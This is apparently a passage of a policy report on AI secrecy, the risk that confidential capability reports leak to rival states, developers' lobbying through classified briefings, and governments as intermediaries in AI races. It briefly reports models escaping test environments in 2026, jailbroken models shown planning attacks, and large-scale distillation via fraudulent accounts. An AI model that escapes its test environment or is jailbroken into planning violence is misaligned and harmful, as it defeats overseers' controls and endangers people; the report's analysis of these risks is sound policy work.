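The best measurements of the effects of secrecy orders come from the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Daniel Gross (2022) studied a programme of about 11,200 orders, which covered roughly one patent application in 25. The Patent Office withdrew nearly all the remaining orders at once on 30 November 1945. How long an invention stayed secret therefore depended mainly on when the inventor applied, from as long as five years for a 1940 application to less than a year for one from early 1945.

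Secret inventions were more important than average, so simply comparing them with open ones would be misleading. Gross compared secret patents with open patents of the same technical class and year, then looked at how the difference changed from early to late applications. He also checked 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open. He excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, many of which stayed secret after the war.

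Longer secrecy led to less later invention. Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer, after comparing each group with similar open patents. Patents that officials had reviewed and left open did not show this pattern, which suggests secrecy was the cause. The difference was largest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on inventions rather than permanently prevented them. Gross found no effect for companies with wartime research contracts, which could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

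Companies that received orders for a large share of their applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect came mostly from small companies and those without government contracts. Gross thinks it more likely that they stopped inventing than that they just stopped applying for patents, because a switch to trade secrets should have been more common among large companies.

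The orders did apparently keep technology out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Starting in 1945, words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books, while words from open patents showed no comparable jump. But the government also classified a lot of research during the war, so the effect can't be attributed to the secrecy orders alone. Public books also don't show what foreign spies had learned.

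### What the law can reach in AI

A capability report consists mostly of findings about what a model can do, which are not inventions, so a secrecy order could not normally cover them. Weights and training methods are closer to inventions, but developers protect them mainly as trade secrets. If a developer applied for a patent on a training method, an agency could ask for a secrecy order, and other developers would have a good reason not to apply. The Act gives the government no power over an inventor who never seeks a patent, as Inman said of cryptography.

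Classification works better for the government's own assessments than for developers' test results. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced it (directly or through someone else). If the NSA scores a model on a classified benchmark, the score clearly qualifies, and a company employee with a security clearance who published it could face prosecution. But a developer's own results existed before the government saw them, so classifying the NSA's copy would bind the officials who read it, but probably not the engineers who wrote the original.

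The answer could change if the government acquired an interest in the work. The House committee warned in 1980 that the more easily the government can claim such an interest, the more private knowledge it can make secret. If the NSA pays a developer to adapt a model for its own use, the government has a good claim to the results. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would probably not make the company's research government property, but no court has had to decide this.

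Nondisclosure agreements can fill some of these gaps. Executive Order 14409 allows for them, and a developer could agree not to publish what government testers found. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year.

| Information | What can keep it secret | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
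| A patent application for a training method | A secrecy order | Whether such an order violates free speech |
| Weights and unpatented methods | The developer's own precautions, or an agreement | Whether Congress could make them secret by law |
| The government's own test results | Classification | Little, if the results concern national security |
| The developer's own test results | An agreement, and trade secret law for officials | Whether classification could bind the developer |
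| Nuclear weapon designs that a model produces | The Atomic Energy Act | Whether the Act can cover designs that no government secret helped to produce |

### How secrecy affects the state-level race

Secrecy can slow a race by keeping know-how from a rival. In 1950 a Navy lawyer told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's new ship paint and defy them to copy it in a reasonable time, but that the patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". Similarly, using an AI model online reveals much less about how to copy it than a description of how the developer trained it would.

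AI methods may be easier to work out than that paint was. Rivals who can see that a capability is possible already know a good deal about where to look for the method. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 about four months later.

If the government hides the capability as well as the method, the rival may also have less reason to hurry. But silence can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

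Secrecy can also delay a country's own safety research by more than it delays a rival. Suppose a country leads by eight months and needs eight months of safety research before it can release a dangerous model. If secrecy holds the rival back by one month but delays the safety research by two, the lead grows to nine months while the research now takes ten. Gross's results make such a delay plausible, especially for researchers without government contracts, who in AI would include many academics, small safety organisations and foreign testers. The delay would be smaller if the government shared safety findings with all its developers and kept only the training methods secret.

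Finally, secrecy can hide evidence that would calm a rival. The NSA declined to comment on Senator Warner's claim about Mythos and classified systems, so if the real result was less alarming than his claim, foreign governments had no official account to correct their impression. An official who wanted to show Beijing a reassuring test result might also need the developer's permission, because the result could contain trade secrets. CAISI has published its results for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, but not its results for unreleased American models.

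## Do confidential reports leak to rival intelligence services?

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of an AI developer's confidential capability report from a government. But a Soviet source obtained a comparable report on the atomic bomb in 1941, and hackers have since broken into several American government systems. Secrecy laws and nondisclosure agreements deter people who fear the penalties, but not foreign spies who have already accepted that risk.

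A central collection of reports is an attractive target. A spy inside the government's testing programme may learn about models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rather than from just one company, and see how they all score on the same classified benchmark, a comparison no single company has. Testers also summarise their findings for non-specialist officials, which saves a foreign analyst a lot of work. A warning is useful only if it reaches several agencies, and each agency adds people and computers that a spy can target.

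The Congressional Research Service warned in July 2026 that malicious actors might target the "possibly sensitive model details and cyber-threat data" that Executive Order 14409 concentrates in federal systems, but it did not cite an actual attack. The threat data may be the more attractive target, because the order's clearinghouse confirms software flaws and coordinates their repair, so its files describe flaws that attackers could exploit until they are repaired.

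### What a rival could learn or take

A rival might learn only that a capability exists. Suppose it reads that an unreleased American model can break into a well-defended network without help. The rival's developers then know that the goal is achievable, and its officials may find more money for it, but they still have to work out how to do it. The news also loses its value once the model is public. If the government has the model for 30 days and trusted partners have it for another 30 before its release, a rival that steals the result on the first day learns it at most two months before the public does.

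A rival gains more from learning how the developer achieved the capability than from learning that the capability exists, because knowing the method spares it failed experiments and helps with later models too. The rival still needs chips and engineers. Test scores alone would not reveal the method, but a developer's answers to officials' questions about training might.

The most damaging loss is the model itself. A rival that copies the weights can run the model as soon as it has enough chips, and can retrain it to remove the safeguards. The rival gains the model's capabilities but doesn't learn how to build the next one, so the benefit fades as better models appear.

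It is unclear whether the American government holds any model weights under the order. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that early access "places a pre-release copy of a frontier model in federal government hands". But the order mentions only "access", which a developer could provide by letting officials use the model on the developer's own servers. Someone who broke into the government's network could then steal test results but not weights. The NSA may want a copy, though, to avoid running a classified benchmark on a private company's computers.

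### The MAUD report

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The report also contained some of the method. It recommended separating uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion and estimated what the plant would cost.

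Britain had been sending the committee's papers to Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, he found that Briggs had put them in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. Oliphant then urged other American physicists to act. Vannevar Bush formally received the final report in early October. On 9 October he described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to speed up the research but to check with him before building anything. The Manhattan Project began the following year.

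By then Moscow also knew about the British work. A scientific panel under Lord Hankey, a British minister, had reviewed the report in September. On 25 September the Soviet intelligence station in London cabled Moscow about the work, and it sent more details soon afterwards. Historians usually identify the source as John Cairncross, Hankey's private secretary, though he denied passing on atomic secrets and some suspect the diplomat Donald Maclean. If Cairncross was the source, the report leaked from the office of the minister reviewing it rather than from a laboratory.

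The Soviet government reacted slowly. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British were planting false information. Stalin did not order work on uranium to resume until September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived and Flyorov had written to him about the silence in foreign journals. In March 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, studied the stolen material. He wrote that it would let his scientists skip laborious stages of research and pointed them towards gaseous diffusion, which they had neglected. He also concluded that they could finish much sooner than they had thought.

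The MAUD report thus helped start programmes in two countries, though Britain had meant to inform only one of them. It influenced Washington within weeks of reaching Bush but took about a year to influence Moscow, partly because Beria could not ask the authors whether it was true. A government that steals an AI test result today cannot question the testers either, but it can partly check the result by running similar tests on public models.

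The comparison with AI is also weaker because developers advertise what their models can do, whereas the world didn't learn that a bomb was possible until August 1945, almost four years after Moscow did. A stolen report on AI capabilities would resemble the MAUD report only if it described something surprising that the developer and the government were keeping from the public.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, joined Peierls's group in Birmingham in 1941 and offered his help to Soviet intelligence the same year. He moved to the United States in late 1943 to work on gaseous diffusion, and to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 closely followed that design, although Soviet scientists already had ideas for a better one, which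 they tested in 1951.

Most historians estimate that espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme one to two years. In 1951, a US congressional committee estimated the saving at 18 months or more. Some think it was smaller, because the programme was short of uranium for much of this time and stolen documents could not fix that. The American government had also published an official history of the Manhattan Project in August 1945 that described which approaches had worked.

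The first Soviet atomic test came just over four years after the first American one. If the usual estimate is right, the gap would have been five or six years without espionage, so spying cut the American lead by between a fifth and a third. Soviet spies stole methods, and Soviet factories still had to produce the plutonium. A state that stole an AI model's weights could catch up in usable capabilities almost at once.

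When Fuchs confessed in January 1950, the Americans realised he had also attended early discussions of the hydrogen bomb. President Truman had just decided to continue work on that weapon. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out programme, partly because they feared Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a head start, and Truman agreed in March. The design Fuchs had heard about turned out not to work. The theft therefore helped to speed up the American programme too, because of what officials imagined the Soviet Union had gained from it.

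### What thieves have taken from American government files

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the US civil service, announced that hackers had stolen the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees. It later said they had also taken background-check records on 21.5 million people and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Applicants for secret work had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use in the background-check records. The hackers had been in the system for about a year before the agency noticed. American officials blamed China, which denied any government involvement.

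A foreign intelligence service could use the files to find an official with large debts or a relative abroad, though the files contained no technology. Some of the people described in them may now handle capability reports or work for AI developers that hire staff with security clearances.

The 2024 intrusion into a US government system that collected security information from chemical plants is a closer parallel to AI reporting, because companies had submitted the information for safety reasons. Plants with dangerous chemicals had to tell CISA what they stored, where their security was weak and how they planned to improve it. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, an intruder got into the system between 23 and 26 January, installed a tool for running commands and used it several times over two days.

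The intrusion may have exposed the plants' security plans and the personal details of workers whom the government had vetted for terrorist ties. But CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any of this information or got past the first device. The agency had encrypted the information and kept the keys where the intruder could not reach them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chemical Facilities Warned of Possible Data Exfiltration Following CISA Breach* notes that Chinese state hackers were among those exploiting flaws in products from that device's maker around that time. CISA has not said who was responsible for the intrusion.

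The agency sent its notification letters on 20 June, almost five months after it found the intruder. If a developer waited that long to learn that someone might have read its test results, a rival could already have used them. The legal authority for the chemical programme had lapsed in July 2023, so the agency was still storing reports that it could no longer require. Executive Order 14409 limits early access to 30 days but sets no date for deleting what officials write down during that time.

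An intelligence agency is not necessarily safer. The NSA receives the most sensitive information under the 2026 order, and in August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the agency. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used one of these tools and disrupted British hospitals. How the tools got out is not publicly known.

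### What thieves have taken from AI companies

An employee committed the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Ding was meanwhile founding a company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document as saying of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that, while Ding was in China, an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be at the office.

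A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison for the remaining counts (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

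The documents Ding took explained how to build the machines that train models. A government test report would rarely contain this information. Google apparently did not notice the copying for many months. Building a working supercomputer would also take much more than the documents, and the verdict did not require proof that Ding had built one.

The dispute has nevertheless reached the two governments. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply and denied that stolen secrets had contributed to the country's progress in AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). So a theft can add to hostility between states even when a court finds too little evidence that a state was behind it.

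Other evidence about the security of AI companies is patchier. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, though apparently not from the systems where the company builds its models. In 2024 researchers at RAND described dozens of ways to steal model weights and concluded that companies could not yet withstand the most capable states without government help. In 2026 the White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report comes from a single source, and the group could have had access to the model without having its weights. The models that got out of test environments in 2026 show that developers had misjudged their own barriers, but they do not prove that an intruder could get in.

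### Theft in simulated AI races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

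Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the game. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking and could steal its rival's work. This sometimes worked even when a government and its companies combined their defences. Teams that had led for most of the game found near the end that they had lost their advantage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such thefts one of the most likely triggers of war in the final phase of a race.

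However, the game encourages theft by giving each team a score for "cyber power" and letting it act in secret. The paper does not count the thefts. The three facilitators had helped to design the game and also wrote the paper, and they had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. Real intelligence chiefs might be more cautious than these players, or more skilled at theft.

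The game also provides little evidence about theft from a government's files, since the typical target was a company's research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues actually favour more reporting. They suggest that compulsory transparency could be critical, even if only officials see the information, because AI research has become so secretive that outsiders understand it poorly.

### How much risk a report adds

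A report increases the risk only if a rival gets something from it that the rival would not otherwise have stolen from the developer or learned from the released model. Suppose a rival has a 20 per cent chance of stealing a secret from a developer within a year, and an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing a copy from the government. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 per cent, so the government's copy adds 8 percentage points. If the developer's security were weaker and the rival had an 80 per cent chance of stealing the secret there, the government's copy would add only 2 percentage points.

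Reporting can lower the total risk of a leak if the government helps the developer with security in return. If such help cut the risk at the company from 20 to 10 per cent, the combined risk would be 19 per cent, slightly less than the 20 per cent when the government had no copy. Such help is a realistic possibility because the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the NSA and other agencies to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include joint testing and technical support. It is not publicly known how much help the companies have received.

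These calculations apply to secrets the developer already holds, such as weights and training methods. The government also creates information that no developer has, including the comparison between companies, the threshold for a covered model and the clearinghouse's combined list of flaws. A thief can get these only from the government or from someone it has told, so all of the risk of their theft comes from the reporting system. Some test results, such as those from versions with weaker guardrails, stay valuable after a model's release because a foreign customer may not be able to reproduce them with the public version.

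### What the order requires

Executive Order 14409 requires protections for access to covered models, including measures against cyberattacks and insider risk. Both matter because an outsider broke into the chemical system, while Fuchs and Ding were insiders with authorized access. Encryption does little to stop someone who is allowed to read the files, so an agency also has to limit who sees a report, record who opens it and watch for unusual copying.

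The order does not expressly extend these protections to the clearinghouse or to the earlier stage, when a company asks whether a model still under development would be covered. General federal rules on information security still apply to both, and the unpublished framework may add the missing protections.

Officials could reduce the risk further by testing models on the developers' servers, keeping scores separate from explanations of method, and deleting detailed records once a model is public. Limiting the number of readers would also help, but too strict a limit would keep reports from people who need them. Briggs kept the British papers in his safe, and the American scientists who needed them did not see them until Oliphant complained. A hospital or power company likewise needs to know which of its systems an AI model can break into, but not how the developer trained the model.

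## Do developers use security briefings to win favourable policy?

A confidential report can mislead a government even if it never leaks, because the developer usually chooses what goes into it. OpenAI and Anthropic want things from the officials they brief, including contracts, electricity, lighter regulation and limits on Chinese competitors. If a company exaggerates a foreign threat to get them, its government may race harder than the facts justify. Much of what the companies have asked for is public, but few people know what they said in private, so their motive to exaggerate is easier to show than any actual exaggeration.

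### Why a closed briefing carries weight

Officials depend on developers for facts about models that few outsiders have used. The NSA and CAISI can run their own tests, but most members of Congress have to judge from what a company shows them. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but closed it in 1995.

A competitor or a sceptical academic can contradict a witness on the same day as a public hearing, but cannot rebut a closed briefing without knowing what was said. If the briefing was classified, the law may also bar a staff member who doubts a claim from asking an outside expert about it.

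American developers can also use a foreign threat to justify many different requests. If China is about to catch up, they can ask the government to pay for data centres, approve power lines faster, override state laws or ban Chinese models, each of which would help them.

A warning from a company that stands to gain from it is informative only if the company would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. Suppose officials see a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese developer is close to a dangerous capability, and an American company would certainly warn them if the developer was close. If the company would also warn them whenever the developer was not close, the chance is still 20 per cent after the warning. If it would give a false alarm in half of those cases, the warning raises the chance to 33 per cent, and if it would do so in only one in twenty, to 83 per cent.

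Hearing from several companies only partly protects officials from misleading briefings. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a poorly informed official can still reach the right decision if the advisers have opposed interests and can prove what they say. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so each has a reason to correct exaggerated claims about the other's models, but neither loses much if officials overestimate China's AI capabilities.

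A model's capabilities can also get its developer a meeting with officials that it would not otherwise have had. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, yet Amodei was at the White House on 17 April. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, reported that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted his views on Mythos. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), the administration wanted wider access to the model and called the meeting "productive and constructive".

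Even news of a secret briefing can be good publicity. In January 2025 a press report said that Altman would brief Trump officials behind closed doors and that OpenAI staff were "jazzed and spooked" by their progress. Fortune (2025) detected "more than a whiff of hype". Altman complained that week that hype on Twitter was out of control.

### The briefings of April 2026

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), the briefings covered the companies' newest models and their implications for critical infrastructure, including the danger to hospitals and power companies. Anthropic was keeping its Mythos Preview model from the public, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. A committee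 aide said the same briefings also touched on a White House memo, issued that day, that accused Chinese actors of copying American models.

OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said that it regularly briefed congressional staff. Both companies were warning the government while also working to supply federal agencies with their models.

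The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said afterwards that such partnerships help "support and protect American AI development" against adversaries like China. That is close to what the companies wanted to hear, but his committee does not control chip exports or energy policy. Nobody has publicly traced a later policy to these two briefings.

Alarming officials can also backfire on companies that want lighter rules. In another briefing that month, committee members saw how someone could use jailbroken models to plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that models needed guardrails.

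In May Anthropic gave the same committee a closed briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos, and the committee's Democrats asked for a classified briefing, according to CyberScoop. A demonstration is better evidence than a slide, but the company usually picks the task, and people who watch one success do not learn how often the model fails.

### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

OpenAI began complaining in private that DeepSeek was distilling its models, or training on their outputs, soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent the House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to do this. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) notes that OpenAI published the memo. DeepSeek could therefore read and answer it, unlike the earlier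 private complaints.

Eleven days later, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the developer that had most alarmed Washington.

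Anthropic identified the developers from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. When it released a new model, it saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the Chinese models improved.

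Anthropic used the accusation to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, which it already supported. Rapid Chinese progress might suggest that the controls were failing. Anthropic answered that much of the progress came from copying, and that copying on this scale also needs advanced chips. The argument may be right, but by this reasoning both slow and fast Chinese progress would justify the controls. An official who hears it should ask what evidence would count against the controls.

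Two weeks before the accusation, Amodei met behind closed doors with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Rabello (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday*, relayed a description of him as "an outspoken advocate for stronger export curbs". It is not publicly known whether he mentioned the copying at the meeting.

The government soon adopted the companies' complaint. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require official assessments of such copying, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued the White House memo the next day. He accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses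 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), a phrase much like Anthropic's. He wrote that the government had its own information, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the companies.

*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critique from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a Reuters report that the State Department sent a cable telling its embassies to raise adversarial distillation abroad. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three developers that Anthropic had accused of the practice. This is the best evidence that a developer's account of a foreign threat influenced policy, though the most influential version of that account was public.

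The Fudan critique argues that American companies are protecting the return on their huge training costs. It notes that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley also trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor comparison is weak because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The critique is stronger on the limits of distillation, which can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot supply the efficient architectures that DeepSeek designed itself.

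### What OpenAI asked for

Seven weeks after the release of DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He counted American state laws and unclear copyright rules among China's advantages. He used the Chinese threat to argue for overriding state laws on frontier models, protecting developers from liability and letting them train on copyrighted work. He also suggested that friendly countries ban Chinese models that create privacy and security risks. He called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without giving a source, though its founder's hedge fund had financed it.

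Lehane publicly proposed that the government receive "learnings and access" from developers "in exchange for" relief from 781 proposed state bills. Companies that took part would also get an easier route to government contracts. OpenAI was therefore offering information about its models as part of a trade for favourable policy.

Some requests predate the 2026 briefings. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the group in 2025 for more energy infrastructure, partly to outpace China. That November, Park's *Support for H.R. 4776* (2025) backed faster construction permits. OpenAI already wanted computing power, and models that were better at hacking gave it a new reason to ask.

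OpenAI used that reason on 26 May 2026, a month after the classified briefings. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026) described a "sharp jump" in models' ability to threaten critical infrastructure and to help defend it. He asked for "strategic compute", a standing government supply of chips, data centres and energy, which he compared to the national petroleum reserve. The White House had reportedly approved $9 billion for the spy agencies' AI needs days earlier, but he wanted something beyond a one-time payment. OpenAI would gain if agencies ran its models on the new machines. But agencies do need secure computers to use any company's frontier model on classified work.

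OpenAI published its fullest proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. In 2025 the company had wanted such cooperation to be "purely voluntary". It now also accepted yearly outside audits, whistleblower protections and enforceable penalties, and it opposed blanket protection from liability.

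Other parts of the blueprint suit OpenAI better. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks. The government would also tighten chip controls, invest in computing and energy, and ban unevaluated frontier models from its own systems, a ban that would probably exclude many Chinese models. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, objects to leaving release decisions with its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asks whether readers would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack.

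### Is it only self-interest?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that it was frightening officials into rules that would suit it and hurt start-ups. Sacks is a technology investor, so he has his own interests in the matter. Amodei replied that Anthropic wanted a national standard, and that the California law it had supported spared companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. This is a fairly good answer about start-ups, but it does not address the chip controls Anthropic favours, which would weaken its Chinese competitors.

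Critics made the opposite complaint about OpenAI, calling its policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to a headline in Fortune's *Sam Altman*. The binding evaluations and audits in the blueprint, published two months later, partly address this criticism.

Some of the companies' actions cost them money. Anthropic told the Financial Times in 2025 that cutting off Chinese-owned customers would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Holding back Mythos Preview also meant forgoing sales, although withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell also generates strong publicity. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 hurt a company in which Amazon had invested.

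People inside the companies have also asked for restraint. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to escape human control. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). In September he predicted that progress on safety would set the pace of OpenAI's work (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). By then he was under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, so he had reasons to sound careful. But a company that cared only about speed and sales would probably not want a government able to slow it down.

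Government tests support the companies' main warning of April 2026, that their models had become dangerous hacking tools. British and American testers later found that the strongest American models could carry out most of a simulated network attack. These tests do not confirm what the companies say about China, however. A developer can assess its own model accurately and still be wrong about a laboratory in Hangzhou that it has never visited.

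A claim can also be true and useful to its author but misleading. In 2025 Anthropic supported its case for chip controls with stories of smugglers who hid processors in fake pregnancy bumps and packed graphics cards alongside live lobsters. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips abroad, dismissed these as "tall tales". Customs officers had reported both cases, but the parts were apparently ordinary computer components, not the advanced chips that the controls cover.

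### Racing against an inflated threat

Suppose the home country leads by 0.4, but briefings convince officials that it leads by only 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the D/e rule gives a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, so the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The country gains nothing, because a rival 0.4 behind would not have overtaken it anyway. The missile gap had a similar effect, when a Soviet lead that did not exist helped to justify building American missiles.

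The rival may then react to the build-up in a way that makes the original claim more accurate. The Fudan critique predicts that American measures against distillation will push other developers to speed up their own basic research. If that happens, a warning that overstated China's independent progress would have helped to increase that progress.

Officials can overestimate a rival's aims as well as its capability. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that the story of a two-sided race to AGI is misleading because Beijing puts long-term development goals first. That may be right about the Chinese government, but DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is his company's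 goal. A briefing that treated the company's goal as the state's would overstate China's commitment to AGI.

Underestimating a rival is dangerous too. Officials who decide that every company warning is a sales pitch may ignore an important one. Accusations of copying could also make officials complacent if they conclude that Chinese developers can only imitate.

### Who can check the companies' claims

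Claims about released Chinese models are the easiest to check, because anyone can download and test many of them. CAISI's May 2026 estimate of an eight-month gap is more precise than Lehane's statement that month that the American lead "cannot be taken for granted". A joint result with Britain's AI Security Institute, like the one on Kimi K3, is stronger evidence than an American estimate alone, because CAISI has a duty to advance American leadership and the British institute does not.

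Checking accusations of copying requires access to the companies' records. The bill on distillation would make the government assess such attacks itself. This could work if officials compared logs from several developers and cloud providers before imposing sanctions, but the assessment would add little if they just accepted each company's summary.

Claims about an unreleased Chinese model or a secret state project are much harder to verify. Intelligence agencies can look for the chips, electricity and specialists that a large project would need, but they may still miss a better training method. Officials can at least ask the company how it knows, and whether it has told the public the same thing. Altman has publicly described Chinese companies as near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'*. If a company gave a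 much more alarming account in private, officials would have good reason to ask for the evidence and show it to a security-cleared expert with no stake in the company.

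## Can a government use the reports to slow the race between its own companies?

A developer that would like to spend two more months testing a dangerous model may release it anyway, because it fears that a competitor is about to release a similar one. The two companies can't easily agree to wait, because each treats its progress as a trade secret and such an agreement might break competition law. But a government that receives confidential reports from both knows how close each is to release. It could act as a trusted intermediary and get both to wait, without telling either what the other has built.

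### How an intermediary would work

Suppose two companies privately tell officials when they expect to have a model with dangerous hacking skills. Company A says May, and company B says July. The officials tell each company that any such model must wait two months for testing and fixes. A then releases its model in July and B in September, so A keeps its two-month lead. A common release date in September would be a worse rule, because A would lose its lead and have less reason to report honestly next time.

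The officials only have to convince A that B will face the same delay, which doesn't require revealing B's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can secretly exceed a safe pace. Officials who saw each AI model before its release could also catch such a company earlier than its rival could.

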